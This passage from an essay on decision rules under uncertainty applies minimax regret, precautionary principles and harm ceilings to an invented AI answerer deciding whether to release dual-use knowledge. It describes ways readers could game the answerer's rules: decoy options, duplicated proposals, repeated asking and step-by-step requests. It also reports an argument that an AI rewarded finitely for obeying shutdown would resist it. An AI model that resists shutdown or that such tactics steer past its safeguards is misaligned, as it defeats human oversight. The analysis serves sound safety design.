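Suppose the developer of the answerer forbids full answers, leaving only the partial answer and withholding. The best payoff in the benign state falls from 300 to 150, so the regret of withholding also falls to 150. The partial answer's largest regret stays at 180, so the answerer now withholds. Without the ban, it would give the partial answer and not the full one, so a ban meant to stop only the most dangerous replies would stop safer ones too.

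The reason is that, with two options and two states, minimax regret gives the same choice as expected value with p = 1/2, the figure that the principle of indifference supplied. At p = 1/2 the partial answer is worth −15, so withholding beats it when those are the only two options. Withholding also beats the full answer when only those two are available, but it loses when all three are (own calculation). With three states, pairwise choices can even form a cycle. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which y beats x, z beats y and x beats z.

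In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called this dependence on the menu a serious defect. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom under which adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. The economist Amartya Sen replied that we can't condemn a rule for breaking such an axiom without looking at the context. Manski adds that the effect on welfare is what matters, and that when the rule picks a single option, no other option dominates it. Both the partial answer and withholding are defensible in the example, so an answerer that switches between them has not made an obvious mistake.

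This defence works better when the planner draws up the options than when people with an interest in the outcome supply them. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the sole best choice in some state can be made to win by adding a suitable new option. A reader who wants the full answer could exploit this by asking for the full answer plus a worldwide training programme. Suppose the programme would save 800,000 lives if the method is benign and lead to 700,000 deaths if it is misusable. The largest regrets, in thousands of lives, become 700 for the programme, 600 for the full answer, 650 for the partial answer and 800 for withholding, so the answerer chooses the full answer as a compromise (own calculation). The added option must be the best in some state, so adding a loud refusal, which is never better than plain withholding, leaves the other options' regrets unchanged.

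Britain's electricity grid operator has used minimax regret to decide which reinforcements of the network to start. Under this rule, a project that the planner rejects can still change which other projects are approved. Anderson and Zachary construct a case in which the planner approves only Y when X, Y and Z are proposed, but approves both X and Y when Z is not proposed. If firms propose the projects, one could block a competitor's project by submitting another that it never expects to build.

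They suggest measuring regret from the median option in each state instead of the best, because one extreme proposal has little effect on a median. Under this rule, the answerer in the example gives the partial answer with or without the training programme, but still withholds when the full answer is missing. If the reader submits three slightly different versions of the programme, the median moves so far that the answerer picks one of them. Duplicates don't affect ordinary regret (own calculation).

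The rule's main attraction is that it needs no probabilities, but keeping that advantage means accepting some dependence on the menu. Anderson and Zachary consider a planner who ranks at least three options by a continuous function of their regrets, in which more regret never counts as better. They prove that if the menu has no influence on the ranking, the planner is minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. The proof covers ordinary regret and regret measured from the mean, but not regret measured from the median.

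### The assumed worst case

Suppose the full answer causes X thousand deaths if the method is misusable, and the partial answer causes 0.3X thousand. In thousands of deaths, the largest regret is 300 for withholding, X for the full answer, and the greater of 150 and 0.3X for the partial answer. The answerer therefore gives the full answer when X is below 150, the partial answer when it is between 150 and 1,000, and nothing when it is above 1,000 (own calculation).

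Under minimax regret, raising the assumed toll from 900,000 deaths to 1.1 million therefore changes the action, even if misuse is extremely unlikely. If p were known to be 5 per cent, the full answer would have the highest expected value until X reached about 4,070, and the partial answer would from there until X reached 9,500 (own calculation). If harm has no upper limit, as with an uncapped power law, minimax regret always leads to withholding, as long as the benefits are limited.

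Exaggerating the benefit has the opposite effect. If the harm stays at 600 and the partial answer keeps half the benefit, the answerer gives the full answer whenever it could save more than 1.2 million lives (own calculation). Campaigners can therefore change the decision by describing a pandemic that the method might stop, or a worse weapon if they oppose release, without showing that either is likely. If both harm and benefit are unlimited, every option has an infinite largest regret, so the rule cannot rank them.

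Adding scenarios does not necessarily help. Anderson and Zachary show that, under fairly general conditions on the shape of the costs, two scenarios are enough to determine the result when a planner sets one continuous quantity, such as how much detail to reveal. With n such quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios are needed.

Anderson and Zachary's main example is the grid operator's 2015 recommendation on how much generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Each megawatt of new capacity cost £49,000, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand counted as a loss of £17,000. The operator had prepared 5 major scenarios and 14 minor variations. Minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts. Two of the minor variations, the most extreme on either side, determined that figure. Analysts could have revised the other 17 scenarios without changing the answer, as long as none became more extreme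 than those two. A government panel reviewing the 2021 recommendation was still worried about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the method largely replaces the problem of choosing probabilities with that of choosing extreme scenarios.

They propose reducing the influence of extreme scenarios by attaching each one to a core scenario and assuming that it is no more likely than that core scenario. Suppose the answerer adds a state in which a full answer leads to 1.2 million deaths and a partial answer to 360,000. The ordinary rule then withholds, because the largest regret is 360 for the partial answer and 300 for withholding. If the answerer assumes only that the new state is no more likely than the original misusable one, the worst case for the partial answer is an even split of probability between the two. Its average regret is then 270, so the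 answerer gives the partial answer (own calculation).

The protection is modest and fails once the extreme toll from a full answer passes 1.4 million. If the answerer can defend the claim that the extreme state is at most a tenth as likely as its core, the limit rises to 5 million (own calculation). But each improvement depends on a claim about relative probability, so this remedy suits an answerer that knows something about the odds but cannot give a full set of probabilities.

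### Splitting the choice

Much of Manski's planning work concerns decisions that a planner can divide. A health service that does not know whether treatment A or B is better can give A to some patients and B to the rest. Giving everyone the same treatment risks a large loss if the other is better. Splitting the patients guarantees some loss but limits its size, just as investors limit their losses by spreading their money across companies.

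Let M(B) be the largest amount by which treatment B could outperform treatment A, and M(A) the largest amount by which A could outperform B. The split that minimises the largest regret gives B to a share M(B)/(M(A) + M(B)) of the patients. When it is uncertain which treatment is better, that share is above zero and below one, so some patients get each treatment. A planner who maximises expected value or uses maximin would normally give everyone the same treatment.

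If the answerer can only give the partial answer or withhold, the formula gives the partial answer a share of 150/(180 + 150), or 5/11. The formula covers only two treatments, so it no longer applies when the full answer is also available. If the answerer then gives the partial answer with probability q and otherwise withholds, its average regret is 300 − 150q in the benign state and 180q in the misusable state. Both are about 164 at q = 10/11, and no mixture that includes the full answer has a lower maximum regret. Randomising lowers the largest regret from 180 to about 164. Making the full answer available doubles the partial answer's share from 5/11 to 10/11, although the answerer never gives the full one (own calculation).

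Whether this is real diversification depends on what the answerer is dividing. Manski assumes a large population in which each patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own treatment. If 10/11 of a million patients receive a treatment, the average result is practically certain. An answerer that randomises over a single method makes one draw, which decides whether the whole world gets the partial answer. The figure of 164 is an average over possible draws, only one of which takes place. If that draw favours release and the method is misusable, 180,000 people die.

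The answerer might instead tell some readers and refuse others. Suppose 1,000 hospitals ask, the benefit is proportional to the number told, and each hospital that learns the partial answer has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it to a weapon maker. Telling 100 hospitals provides a tenth of the benefit but gives a 63 per cent chance of a leak. Telling 800 makes a leak almost certain. No share of hospitals brings the largest regret noticeably below 180, so the advantage of splitting disappears (own calculation). If a leak also reached the other hospitals, telling a few would amount to a lottery on whether to publish. People can also get around random refusals by asking again. Someone who has a 10/11 chance of getting the partial answer on each attempt has a 99 per cent chance of getting it within two attempts (own calculation).

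Vaccination is a closer parallel, because one person's vaccination also protects others. Manski has studied a planner who knows how well a vaccine protects the people who receive it, but knows only that illness among everyone else does not rise as more people are vaccinated. Using data from one population with a known vaccination rate, the planner can rule out some rates as dominated and choose among the rest by minimax regret. The simple formula for splitting no longer applies, but minimax regret still does. For hazardous knowledge, the corresponding assumption would be that the chance of misuse never falls as more people learn the method. This is plausible, but it could fail if wider access helped defenders more than attackers.

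Diversification applies best when the answerer handles many methods and whether one can be misused doesn't depend on whether the others can. It could then release partial answers for ten out of every eleven methods, chosen at random, and the average regret per method would be close to the calculated value. But the losses have to be small enough to average out, because a catastrophe that destroyed the hospitals would also destroy the benefits of every other release.

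Handling requests together also produces an odd result, which Anderson and Zachary illustrate with two identical projects whose costs add up. A planner approves either project when considering it alone, but approves only one when considering both. Similarly, if six methods with the payoffs in the example are either all benign or all misusable, an answerer gives six partial answers when it considers them one at a time, but gives five and withholds one when it considers them together (own calculation).

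Manski points out that splitting also helps the planner learn from one group of patients how to treat the next. His adaptive version of the rule recalculates the split for each new group using the results from earlier groups, without sacrificing any group's interests for the sake of later ones. Learning this way works less well for an answerer, because a weapons programme may hide its results for years and its victims may not belong to the group that received the answer.

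### When regret favours publishing everything

Kitagawa and Vu apply minimax regret to the release of findings. In their model, a policymaker chooses between an existing treatment and a new one, and a study estimates the difference between them. The journal always publishes statistically significant results but may suppress others. If the journal publishes the study, the policymaker's best rule is to adopt the new treatment when the estimate is positive. If it doesn't, the policymaker has no indication of which treatment is better, and the best rule is to choose each with probability 1/2.

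Kitagawa and Vu prove that the journal minimises the largest regret by publishing every result. Even a weak study gives some indication of which treatment is better, and without it the choice is a coin toss. If the journal suppresses all the insignificant results, the largest regret rises from about 0.17 to 0.51 times the study's standard error (own calculation). Numerical results suggest the same conclusion when the policymaker weights one kind of mistake more heavily, but they have not proved it.

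The model includes a cost of publication, which represents the attention that one paper draws away from others. This cost has no effect on the result because Kitagawa and Vu define regret as the loss from choosing the wrong treatment, and the policymaker's choice of treatment does not change the cost of publication. Ignoring the cost is reasonable when it is a small loss of attention. But if the cost were a million deaths from a weapon, it would drop out of the formula in the same way, and the result would still be to publish.

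A regret calculation includes a hazard only if it covers the decision to publish, as the payoff table does. If misuse does no harm, the full answer is at least as good as the others in both states, so it has no regret, which agrees with Kitagawa and Vu. Once the assumed harm from a full answer exceeds 150,000 deaths, minimax regret no longer favours publishing in full.

Kitagawa and Vu's result also changes with the decision maker. Alexander Frankel and Maximilian Kasy had earlier found that, when the policymaker has prior beliefs and publication is costly, a journal should publish only results that shift those beliefs enough. Kitagawa and Vu consider a policymaker who uses minimax regret and an editor who has prior beliefs and maximises expected welfare, including the cost of publication. That editor publishes everything when the cost is low and suppresses all the insignificant results when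 it is high. An editor worried about weapons would often want to suppress the significant results instead, because a clear finding that a method works is more useful to an attacker than an inconclusive one. The model does not allow the editor to suppress a significant result, however high the cost of publication.

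## Precautionary rules

Minimax regret weighs deaths from a weapon and deaths from the lack of a cure equally. Precautionary rules give more weight to the harm that an action might cause, even before anyone has shown that it would. This idea, usually called the precautionary principle, has shaped environmental treaties, health policy and the regulation of new technology. Its versions range from a reminder not to wait for proof of harm before taking precautions to a ban on anything that might cause a catastrophe.

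The most often quoted precautionary rule is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under this rule, when damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against environmental harm. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) finds this close to a truism, because no reasonable rule would wait for full certainty. He contrasts it with a later version by Terje Aven, which drops the cost condition. Aven's version requires people to take precautions or give up an activity if it could have serious consequences and the science is uncertain.

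Sunstein's *Precautions & nature* (2008) describes a stronger version that shifts the burden of proof, so that nobody should take a step that risks harm until someone has shown that it is safe. The strictest version puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of every benefit.

| Version | What triggers it | What the answerer must do | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse | A serious but unproven threat | Take cost-effective safeguards | All three options stay open |
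| Precautions or nothing | Serious possible harm and uncertain science | Add safeguards or withhold | Rules out the full answer |
| Burden of proof | Serious possible harm and no proof of safety | Withhold until somebody proves safety | Withholding |
| Catastrophe first | Any difference in the chance of catastrophe | Minimise that chance, then compare benefits | Withholding |

*The versions as rules for an answerer, applied to the original payoff table.*

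Under the Rio version, an answerer could not justify giving the full answer merely by saying that nobody has proved the method can be misused, although the rule leaves every option open. The answerer would have to consider leaving out the hardest step, but it would need another rule to decide whether doing so is cost-effective. By expected value, leaving out the step is worthwhile only when p is above 0.263.

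The choice under the strictest version depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe means more than 100,000 deaths, only withholding the answer avoids one. If it means more than 500,000, the partial answer also avoids one, and the answerer can choose between withholding and answering partially by comparing their benefits.

### Who has to prove what

A rule that imposes a burden of proof must also specify how much proof is enough. Suppose the answerer withholds a method until someone shows that fewer than 1 in 100 comparable methods lead to misuse. With complete records, 299 past releases with no misuse would meet this standard with 95 per cent confidence (own calculation). The historical records in the example could never meet it, because historians could not trace 40 per cent of the releases, and all of those might have led to misuse.

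When the evidence is this poor, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. If opponents of release had to show that the rate was above 26.3 per cent, the point at which the full answer stops having the highest expected value, they would also fail, because the records are consistent with a rate of 3 per cent. The answerer would then give the full answer.

A strict standard can also lead to more deaths when the evidence is good. A method with a known 2 per cent chance of misuse fails the 1 per cent test, although giving the full answer would save 282,000 more lives on average than withholding it (own calculation).

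Supporters of precaution often expect it to produce more research, since people who want approval must supply evidence. *Risk Assessment under Ambiguity* (Heyen, Goeschl and Wiesenfarth, 2015) tests this expectation with a model in which a precautionary regulator assumes the worst case within a set of probabilities. One example is based on a 2011 outbreak of toxic *E. coli* in the European Union, when officials blamed Spanish cucumbers and growers lost heavily before further tests pointed to bean sprouts from a German farm. In a simplified version of the officials' choice, a regulator using a single probability commissions a medium amount of research, while the precautionary regulator commissions more.

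In Heyen and colleagues' second example, a regulator decides whether to approve a pesticide, and refusing approval has a payoff of zero whether or not the pesticide is harmful. The expectation fails here because a regulator who assumes the pesticide is probably harmful expects research to end in refusal anyway, and so sees less value in doing it. They conclude that a precautionary mandate will often leave a regulator less well informed.

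The answerer's original payoff table resembles the pesticide case, and assuming the worst can raise or lower the value of information. With a probability range of 3 to 43 per cent, a perfect test of whether the method is misusable is worth 163,000 lives to an answerer that assumes the worst and 138,000 to one that uses the midpoint. If the range runs up to 60 per cent, the figures are 120,000 and 159,000 respectively (own calculation).

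### Gardiner's conditions

In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when strict precaution makes sense. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) discusses the essay at length. Gardiner begins with a choice between a gamble that either pays $100 or gets you shot and one that either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks like the better choice.

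Gardiner borrowed his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities and care little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the rejected options must have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept. When all three conditions hold and the threat is realistic, Gardiner would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

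In the example, the full answer could lead to 600,000 deaths, which is unacceptable by most standards. The answerer also lacks a reliable probability, although its range of 3 to 43 per cent is some help. But the condition about gains clearly fails, because the full answer could save 300,000 lives, compared with a guaranteed zero from withholding. Gardiner's conditions therefore do not justify withholding the method.

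They would justify it if the method were a slightly quicker way to make a medicine that hospitals already had in plenty. If the method could save 50 lives and its misuse would still cause 600,000 deaths, expected value would favour withholding over the full answer whenever p was above about 1 in 12,000, and minimax regret would favour withholding without needing a probability (own calculation). This is one of Sunstein's objections. People should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe when they give up almost nothing by doing so, and they hardly need a special principle to reach that conclusion.

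In practice, disputes tend to arise because precaution is expensive. Gardiner thought that climate change met his conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein replies that the cuts required under maximin would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. Gardiner also applied the conditions to genetically modified crops, an example that Sunstein thinks looks worse in hindsight. An answerer could make a similar mistake, because the benefits of a method that nobody has used are easy to underrate.

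Economists had a different complaint about Rawls, arguing that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this complaint when the chooser has no probabilities, since the economists assume that there are some. He accepts that it has force when people know that the chance of disaster lies within a low range. If the answerer knew that p was between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, it would be hard to defend giving up 300,000 lives to avoid the worst case.

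### When every option is dangerous

Precautions have their own dangers. Microbes can clean up an oil spill but might spread out of control, so a rule against risky steps counts against both using them and leaving the oil in place. In "Precautions & nature", Sunstein argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent because every option carries risk. A rule that forbids creating a risk of harm therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

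Withholding did not have this problem in the original table because it scored zero in both states. Suppose the answerer adds a third state, in which an epidemic will kill 800,000 people unless hospitals have the method. The full answer would prevent all those deaths, and the partial answer half of them.

| Option | Benign | Misusable | Needed for the epidemic | Worst payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
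| Full answer | +300 | −600 | 0 | −600 |
| Partial answer | +150 | −180 | −400 | −400 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | −800 | −800 |

*Invented payoffs in thousands of lives. The epidemic column measures against a world without the epidemic.*

A rule against any option that might lead to 100,000 deaths now forbids all three. Maximin still selects one, but its choice changes from withholding to the partial answer. It would select the partial answer even if the chance of the epidemic were one in a billion. If misuse of the full answer would kill 350,000 people instead of 600,000, maximin would select the full answer (own calculation).

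The change also depends on the baseline used in the new column. If payoffs there are measured against withholding, as in the other two columns, they are +800 for the full answer, +400 for the partial answer and 0 for withholding. The facts are the same, but the worst payoff for withholding is again zero, so maximin withholds. An answerer that treats deaths from inaction as forgone gains will always find inaction safe. Minimax regret gives the partial answer under either baseline (own calculation).

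Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic would exclude the one in a billion epidemic, but someone has to decide how likely a realistic threat must be. Calculating expected value also requires a probability. Suppose the method has a 50 per cent chance of being misusable. The answerer would withhold if the epidemic were left out of the calculation, but with it included, the partial answer has a higher expected value than withholding once the probability of the epidemic state is above 6 per cent, if that probability is subtracted from that of the benign state (own calculation).

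According to Stefánsson, the philosopher Katie Steele and some others think the principle tells people to be careful when they set up a decision problem, not which option to choose. An answerer following this advice would look for dangers in both releasing and withholding, put them all in the table, and then use some other rule to decide. This avoids Sunstein's objection, but the principle no longer settles whether to answer.

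### Deciding without probabilities

In a 2024 essay, Sunstein examines how far a regulator can base decisions on payoffs alone. Bayesians object that every choice implies a probability. Sunstein answers that observers could infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this would not show that the dogs never face real uncertainty.

If people can set limits on an unknown quantity, he recommends break-even analysis. A regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having wherever in that range the true benefit lies. Applied to the original table, the same method lets the answerer reject withholding without settling on a misuse rate. At every rate from 3 to 43 per cent, the partial answer saves lives on average compared with withholding, from about 140,000 at 3 per cent to 8,000 at 43 per cent (own calculation).

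Break-even analysis stops working when both benefits and harms could be anything from zero to enormous. Sunstein then asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. If a technology could bring $2 billion a year and lose at most $10 million, maximin would ban it, which seems foolish. If the amounts were reversed, a ban would seem sensible. The invented example falls between these cases because withholding avoids a possible 600,000 deaths but gives up a possible 300,000 lives saved, and neither number is small enough to ignore.

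Sunstein also imagines a society facing up to 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards, some with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. Under maximin, the society would spend everything on the catastrophes and leave nothing for the lesser hazards. An answerer that handles many requests has a similar problem. If it received requests for 20 methods like the one in the example and only one could be misused, withholding them all would prevent 600,000 deaths but fail to save 5.7 million lives (own calculation).

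He concludes that no simple rule covers the hardest cases, and that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting is unwise. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions. This is hard to reconcile with his own objections, because excessive precautions can also kill people.

### The incoherence theorems

Ahteensuu (2007) distinguishes several arguments against the precautionary principle. Some are objections to the principle itself, and others only to its use in a particular setting. Gardiner's conditions fail in the example, but this supports only the second kind of objection. Peterson (2006) objects to the principle itself in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, arguing from two impossibility theorems that no version of it is a reasonable guide to decisions with possibly fatal outcomes.

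His first theorem concerns a rule with two parts: the chooser should prefer the act less likely to have a fatal outcome, and should be indifferent if both acts are equally likely to have one. But most people also accept that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Suppose two versions of an answer carry the same chance of catastrophe, but one is less likely to give patients a bad rash. Most people would prefer that version, yet under the rule the chooser should be indifferent. A defender of the rule can avoid this conflict by dropping the second part and using ordinary benefits and harms to break ties.

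Peterson's other version is less strict, requiring precaution only when the probability of the fatal outcome is not negligible and one act is sufficiently more likely than the other to cause it. Stefánsson proves that ignoring small differences in probability in this way leads to circular preferences, assuming a technical condition and that a large enough ordinary benefit can outweigh a small enough increase in catastrophic risk.

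Suppose an answerer can reveal its method in ten steps. Each step saves 30,000 lives and adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, and the answerer ignores differences in that chance of less than one point. It prefers revealing one step to none, two to one, and so on up to ten. But revealing all ten adds five points, so under the same rule it also prefers withholding the method to revealing all of it. A reader could exploit this by asking for one step at a time. The answerer could prevent this by comparing the total it would have revealed after each reply with revealing nothing, but it would then refuse steps that it considers worthwhile when it compares them with what it has already revealed.

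The alternative is to ignore any catastrophic risk below a fixed threshold. This can avoid circular preferences, but Stefánsson proves that it violates another condition, that an overall ranking should agree with the rankings of its parts. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and two unrelated methods each carry a 0.6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each method is fit for release when judged separately, but together they carry a chance of about 1.2 per cent (own calculation), so the answerer must withhold one. To apply the threshold properly, the answerer would have to evaluate together everything it will ever release, which Stefánsson says is not feasible.

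Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that Peterson's theorems require people to compare the likelihoods of outcomes and rank every outcome by value, which they often cannot do in the cases where precaution matters most. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, defended the result and sketched how to extend it to values that people cannot compare. Boyer-Kassem rejected this defense in his second reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017).

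In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) gives versions of the theorems that avoid much of what Boyer-Kassem objected to. They allow some likelihoods to be incomparable, as they are when an answerer has a credible set of probabilities. The chooser also no longer has to rank all the options, only to judge which ones on a given menu are acceptable. The contradictions remain even with these changes. Defenders can still say that the principle is for cases in which nobody can list the outcomes, but Stewart doubts that it has any interesting use there.

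Daniel Steel (not Katie Steele) accepts these results but still defends the precautionary principle. According to Stefánsson, Steel takes them to show which parts of standard decision theory a defender must reject. This position is consistent, but it causes more problems for an answerer than for a government making a single decision, because thousands of readers can probe the answerer for inconsistencies.

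### Weights for unlisted dangers

All these arguments concern dangers that somebody has listed. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, derive a form of precaution from dangers that nobody has thought of. In ordinary decision theory, a state is either possible or not. They instead give each state a weight from 0 to 1, called its degree of membership, and add a "none of the above" state with its own weight. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to 1, so the chooser can raise one without lowering the others.

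The payoffs in the unlisted state are unknown, but the chooser may be able to bound how much worse a risky option would do there than a safe one. The weights then enter the usual rules. One rule multiplies each payoff by the weight of its state and adds up the results, much as expected value does. Another multiplies each regret by the weight of its state and picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Dominitz and Manski set aside a weighted maximin rule because it can treat an impossible state as the worst case. This happens when every payoff is positive, because a zero weight reduces all the payoffs in the impossible state to zero.

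Suppose the answerer can choose only between the partial answer and withholding, and gives the benign state a weight of 1 and the misusable state a weight of 0.5. The partial answer then has the higher weighted sum, by 150 − 90 = 60, and the smaller weighted regret, 90 against 150. Suppose also that in the unlisted state the partial answer would be between 200 and 2,000 worse than withholding, in thousands of lives.

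| Weight on the unlisted state | Weighted sum | Weighted minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Partial answer | Partial answer |
| 0.05 | No ranking | Partial answer |
| 0.1 | No ranking | Withholding |
| 0.4 | Withholding | Withholding |

*Own calculation from invented weights.*

The weighted sum favours withholding only if even the smallest possible surprise would cancel the partial answer's advantage. Minimax regret depends on the largest possible surprise, so it favours withholding sooner, at a weight of 0.075.

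The example leads to precaution because it assumes that every surprise counts against answering. Dominitz and Manski take that assumption from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who apply the precautionary principle when one option is well understood, the other has consequences that depend on unknown unknowns, and most surprises are unpleasant. But withholding can bring surprises too, such as an unforeseen epidemic. If the unlisted state could favour either option by up to 2,000, the weighted sum would never favour withholding, and minimax regret would rank the two options equally at any weight above 0.075 (own calculation). Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to put a weight on "none of the above", and they plan to study whether real decision makers can use such weights.

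### Harms that outrank every benefit

The rule that avoiding catastrophe comes first implies that no benefit, however large, can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. It therefore violates the continuity axiom behind expected value. Some writers, including Nassim Taleb and colleagues, apply the rule only to ruin, a loss that ends everything.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for a ranking of this kind in AI systems. Their main example is an instruction to shut down. If a system gets a fixed bonus for obeying but has enough tasks left to finish, the combined value of those tasks will exceed the bonus, and the system will do better by resisting. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but every obedient action would then have infinite value, and the system would have no basis for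 preferring good work to bad.

One decision rule gives each action a two-part score, called a lexicographic utility. The system compares actions by obedience first, and by usefulness only when they tie on obedience. This suits a shutdown instruction because a system either obeys it or does not, so ties are common.

Almost every action has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Benavoli and colleagues would rank "do not kill" as the top rule, but they point out that a literal reading might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee, since any drive could kill someone. They think such rules can still work if the surroundings can handle the result, as when a qualified pilot takes over after an autopilot shuts down. Similarly, withholding knowledge is a safe fallback only if people can manage without it.

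In the epidemic example, a small change in probability can change which option ranks first. Suppose catastrophe means more than 100,000 deaths and the method has a 5 per cent chance of being misusable. Withholding has the lowest chance of catastrophe if the chance of the epidemic state is 4 per cent, but the full answer has the lowest if that chance is 6 per cent. The partial answer, which was the maximin choice, always ranks last because it leads to catastrophe in both bad states (own calculation).

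Two estimated chances of catastrophe will also almost never be exactly equal, so the benefits would almost never affect the decision. A difference of one in a trillion could block the release of a cure for millions of people. The answerer could avoid this by ignoring small differences or small chances, but it would then face the problems that Stefánsson's theorems identify.

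## Limits on the chance of harm, and how small risks add up

A harm limit allows risks up to a fixed ceiling, unlike the strictest precautionary rule. The answerer estimates the chance that an answer will lead to a specified harm and withholds the answer if the estimate is above the ceiling, whatever the benefit.

A 1 per cent ceiling on the chance of harm can be too strict or too loose. If the method in the example has a 2 per cent chance of being misusable, the ceiling blocks the full answer, for an expected net loss of 282,000 lives. If misuse would kill 100 million people and had a 0.9 per cent chance, the ceiling would allow the full answer, for an expected net loss of about 603,000 lives. In a choice between the full answer and withholding, the ceiling leads to the same decisions as maximising expected value only if misuse would kill 29.7 million people (own calculation).

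The result depends on what counts as harm, as it does under the strictest precautionary rule. The partial answer also has a 2 per cent chance of causing deaths, so the limit blocks it too, unless the limit applies only to disasters that kill more than 200,000 people.

Despite these faults, a fixed limit has practical advantages. It requires no estimate of the benefit, and no one can override it by promising a larger benefit. People can also agree on it before they want a particular answer. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recommends agreeing on limits in advance for physics experiments, and wants experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

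Before the first atomic bomb tests, scientists considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no such figure in the scientists' analysis. The scientists had argued in it that a runaway reaction was physically unreasonable. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested in 2000 that Compton had made the number up.

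### Measuring the risk that an answer adds

A 2026 design called the Scientist AI includes a guardrail that checks answers with a disinterested Predictor. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the risk of harm by at least a threshold, α, compared with abstaining. Bengio and colleagues measure this increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it does not. An answer that makes harm less likely counts as an increase of zero.

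An α of 0.69 blocks any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm. The table applies this threshold at two baselines.

| Chance of harm if the system abstains | Chance at which the guardrail blocks the answer | Added chance | Added expected deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 per cent | 1.98 per cent | 0.98 percentage points | 5,881 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.6 |

*Own calculation, assuming that the harm kills 600,000 people.*

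The same threshold therefore permits about 9,800 times as much added risk at the higher baseline. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to three in a million fails, although it adds only 1.2 expected deaths, while one that raises it from 1 to 1.9 per cent passes and adds 5,400 (own calculation).

Designers can change the baseline by redefining the harm. If the harm is any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people within ten years, the median forecast of 0.3 per cent a year implies a baseline of about 3 per cent, and one answer could add as much as 2.8 percentage points and still pass (own calculation). If the harm is an epidemic caused by this particular method, the baseline is close to zero, so the same answer fails.

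Very small baselines cause another problem. Log-odds are infinite when a probability is 0 or 1, so Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small number ε with ε. If ε were 1 in 10,000 and an answer raised the chance of harm from 1 in a million to 90 in a million, the measured increase would be zero.

The risks from answers that pass individually can still add up. Ten answers that each multiply the odds of harm by 1.9 would all pass, but together they would raise a one in a million chance of harm to about 6 in 10,000 (own calculation). Bengio and colleagues therefore define a separate limit, A_safe, on how much the whole deployment can increase the log-odds of harm compared with a policy of never answering anything.

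The limit A_safe defines which Predictors count as dangerous; the guardrail does not keep a running total and stop when it reaches A_safe. A theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor at R × C. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million (own calculation). Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but the theorem assumes a bound on C without proving it.

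The theorem also does not cover people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm, which is the main danger in the example. The guardrail can still screen for misuse if its designers include the weapon in their definition of harm, but the theorem does not guarantee that the screening will work.

Both limits assume that abstaining is the cautious choice, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. They add that an AI system that takes actions needs a cautious default. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic that the full answer would prevent, and a 5 per cent chance that the method leads to a weapon. Answering would halve the risk of disaster. The guardrail lets the answer through if harm includes both kinds of disaster, but blocks it if harm means only weapons.

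### Small risks repeated

Someone who answers questions takes risks repeatedly. If each answer has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through n answers without one is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent after 10,000 answers and 99.995 per cent after 100,000 (own calculation).

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their version of precaution on this arithmetic. They are concerned with ruin, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can no longer play. If taking one small risk of ruin is reasonable, then so is taking another, and repetition eventually makes ruin certain. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They add that the harm from ruin lasts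 forever and is therefore infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

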